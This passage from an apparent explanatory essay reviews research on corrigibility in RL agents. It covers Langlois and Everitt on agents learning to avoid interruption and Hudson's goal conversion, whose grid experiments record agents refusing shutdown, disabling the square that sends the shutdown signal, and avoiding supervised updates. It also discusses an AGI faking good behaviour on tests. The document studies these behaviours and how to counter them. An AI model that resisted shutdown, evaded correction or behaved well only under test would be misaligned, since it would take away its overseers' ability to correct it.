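An agent can also learn to avoid its supervisors without predicting anything about its reward code. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what agents learn when the actions they choose are sometimes replaced.

Suppose a robot can reach a shelf through a hallway, where its supervisor stops it half the time, or by a longer route worth 8. Continuing from the hallway is worth 10, and stopping there is worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values the hallway by the best action available there, which is worth 10, so the robot keeps using the hallway. Sarsa, another algorithm, in its usual form learns from the actions that actually follow. Their average value is 5, so the robot learns to take the longer route. Langlois and Everitt show that a variant of Sarsa, which uses the action the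 agent would have chosen, ignores the interventions as Q-learning does.

A critic that learns from whatever situation comes next is closer to the usual form of Sarsa. If programmers often interrupted a brain-like AGI in a particular setting, the stored value of that setting could fall, and the system might start to avoid it. The work on interruption concerns replaced actions, not edited rewards. But Everitt and colleagues suggest a connection, since some forms of Sarsa may naturally account for changes in the reward code, while Q-learning may ignore them.

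### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to convert a goal into one that accepts updates. Corrigibility here means that a goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid legitimate corrections or shutdown. The conversion changes how the agent scores its actions:

1. For each action, predict the total reward it would lead to under the original goal, and give the agent that amount immediately. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent ignores later rewards. An action that prevents an update still scores well at this stage, because the prediction includes what the old goal would gain in the long run.
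2. Let the agent reject updates at no cost whenever it chooses an action. It then has no reason to pay for another way of preventing them.
3. Score every action as if the agent had rejected updates, whether or not it did. Accepting an update no longer lowers the score.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting.

If Q is the predicted total under the original goal, the final score is

score = Q(action, with updates rejected) + δ if the agent accepts updates

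where δ is the bonus. Suppose a job is worth 10, preventing an update costs 1, and an update would end the job. With a bonus of 0.5, the scores are as follows.

| Choice | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job and reject the update | 10 | 10 |
| Do the job and accept the update | 0 | 10.5 |
| Pay to prevent the update, and reject any that comes | 9 | 9 |
| Pay to prevent the update, but accept any that comes | 9 | 9.5 |

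The agent now does the job and accepts the update. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't value avoiding updates for its own sake. The agent has a reason not to interfere only if interfering has some downside for it, so the programmers would have to make sure there is one.

Hudson tested the method on two small grids. In the first, an agent crossed two squares on its way to a goal, and each active square had a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. Only one square's signal was legitimate. The agent could disable either square with a button, and could also refuse the legitimate signal. Hudson trained five versions of the agent 64 times each. The table shows the results when only the legitimate square was active.

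| Version | Accepted shutdown | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 8% | 89% |
| Small reward for accepting shutdown | 8% | 88% |
| Large reward for accepting shutdown | 9% | 89% |
| Unable to refuse shutdown | 2% | 70% |
| Converted goal | 92% | 8% |

When Hudson took away the agent's ability to refuse the shutdown signal, it learned to stop the signal from being sent by disabling the square, which it did in about 80% of runs.

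The comparison with the large reward is less informative. That version earned 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal, so it should have accepted. But Hudson had first trained every version on examples that refused shutdown, so some of the differences may reflect how easily each version learned as well as what its goal favoured.

In the second experiment, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update to a policy that avoided unripe fruit. The standard agent rejected the update in about 95% of runs. The agent with the converted goal accepted it in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on how much fruit there was. A large reward for accepting worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

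The agent that couldn't reject updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces per run, compared with 5.15 other unripe pieces. These counts contradict Hudson's text, which says the agent avoided the unsupervised fruit. The agent was avoiding an experience that would have changed its behaviour, but it had learned to do so from repeated updates during training, not by working out their effects in advance.

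Neither experiment shows what happens to stored values after an edit, because an accepted update either shut the agent down or replaced its policy with one Hudson had already trained.

Hudson's method can use a critic trained by TD learning, which learns long-run values under the original goal. The part that chooses actions learns from those estimates plus the bonus. The agent uses the same estimate to score accepting and rejecting an update, so it still prefers accepting even when the estimate is wrong. But an agent that always accepts updates has no experience of rejecting them. Hudson suggests having the agent reject a small share of updates at random, and notes that the critic can also learn from ordinary actions when nobody has sent an update.

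Byrnes's design already resembles the first step, because each thought immediately gets a valence based on the critic's long-range estimate. The other steps would be harder to add. The reward code would need a trained predictor to signal when a thought involves accepting an update. The method would also need to cover every TD update through which an edit reaches the critic. Otherwise, the system could accept the new code but avoid the experiences that would train its critic to follow it.

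### Retraining the system while it can't choose

The programmers could pause the system, install the new code and retrain the critic on rescored records before letting the system act again. They could also stage the experiences it would otherwise avoid. Either approach would give the system much less chance to avoid retraining, but both have drawbacks.

In Byrnes's account, the thought that is active when a reward arrives gets most of the credit. If the system recognises a staged retraining exercise and is thinking about the exercise when the reward arrives, the new value may attach to such exercises and only weakly to the system's ordinary work.

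The records for offline retraining come from the system's own past choices, so a system that had avoided certain situations for years would have little relevant experience to rescore. The programmers also could not use the system while they retrained it, and they would have to repeat the work on any other copies.

The programmers would then need to check whether the retraining had worked. Good behaviour alone would be weak evidence, because a system that still had its old values and recognised the test could behave as they hoped. Inspecting the critic's estimates could help if the programmers could tell which thoughts those estimates referred to.

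All of this assumes that the system lets the programmers pause it. Byrnes divides training into an early period, when an AGI is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its values, and a later one, when it could interfere and has to be willing to refrain. He doesn't think it's realistic to make interference impossible for a highly capable system. Edits would be easier in the early period, but some dangerous motivations might not become apparent until the later one.
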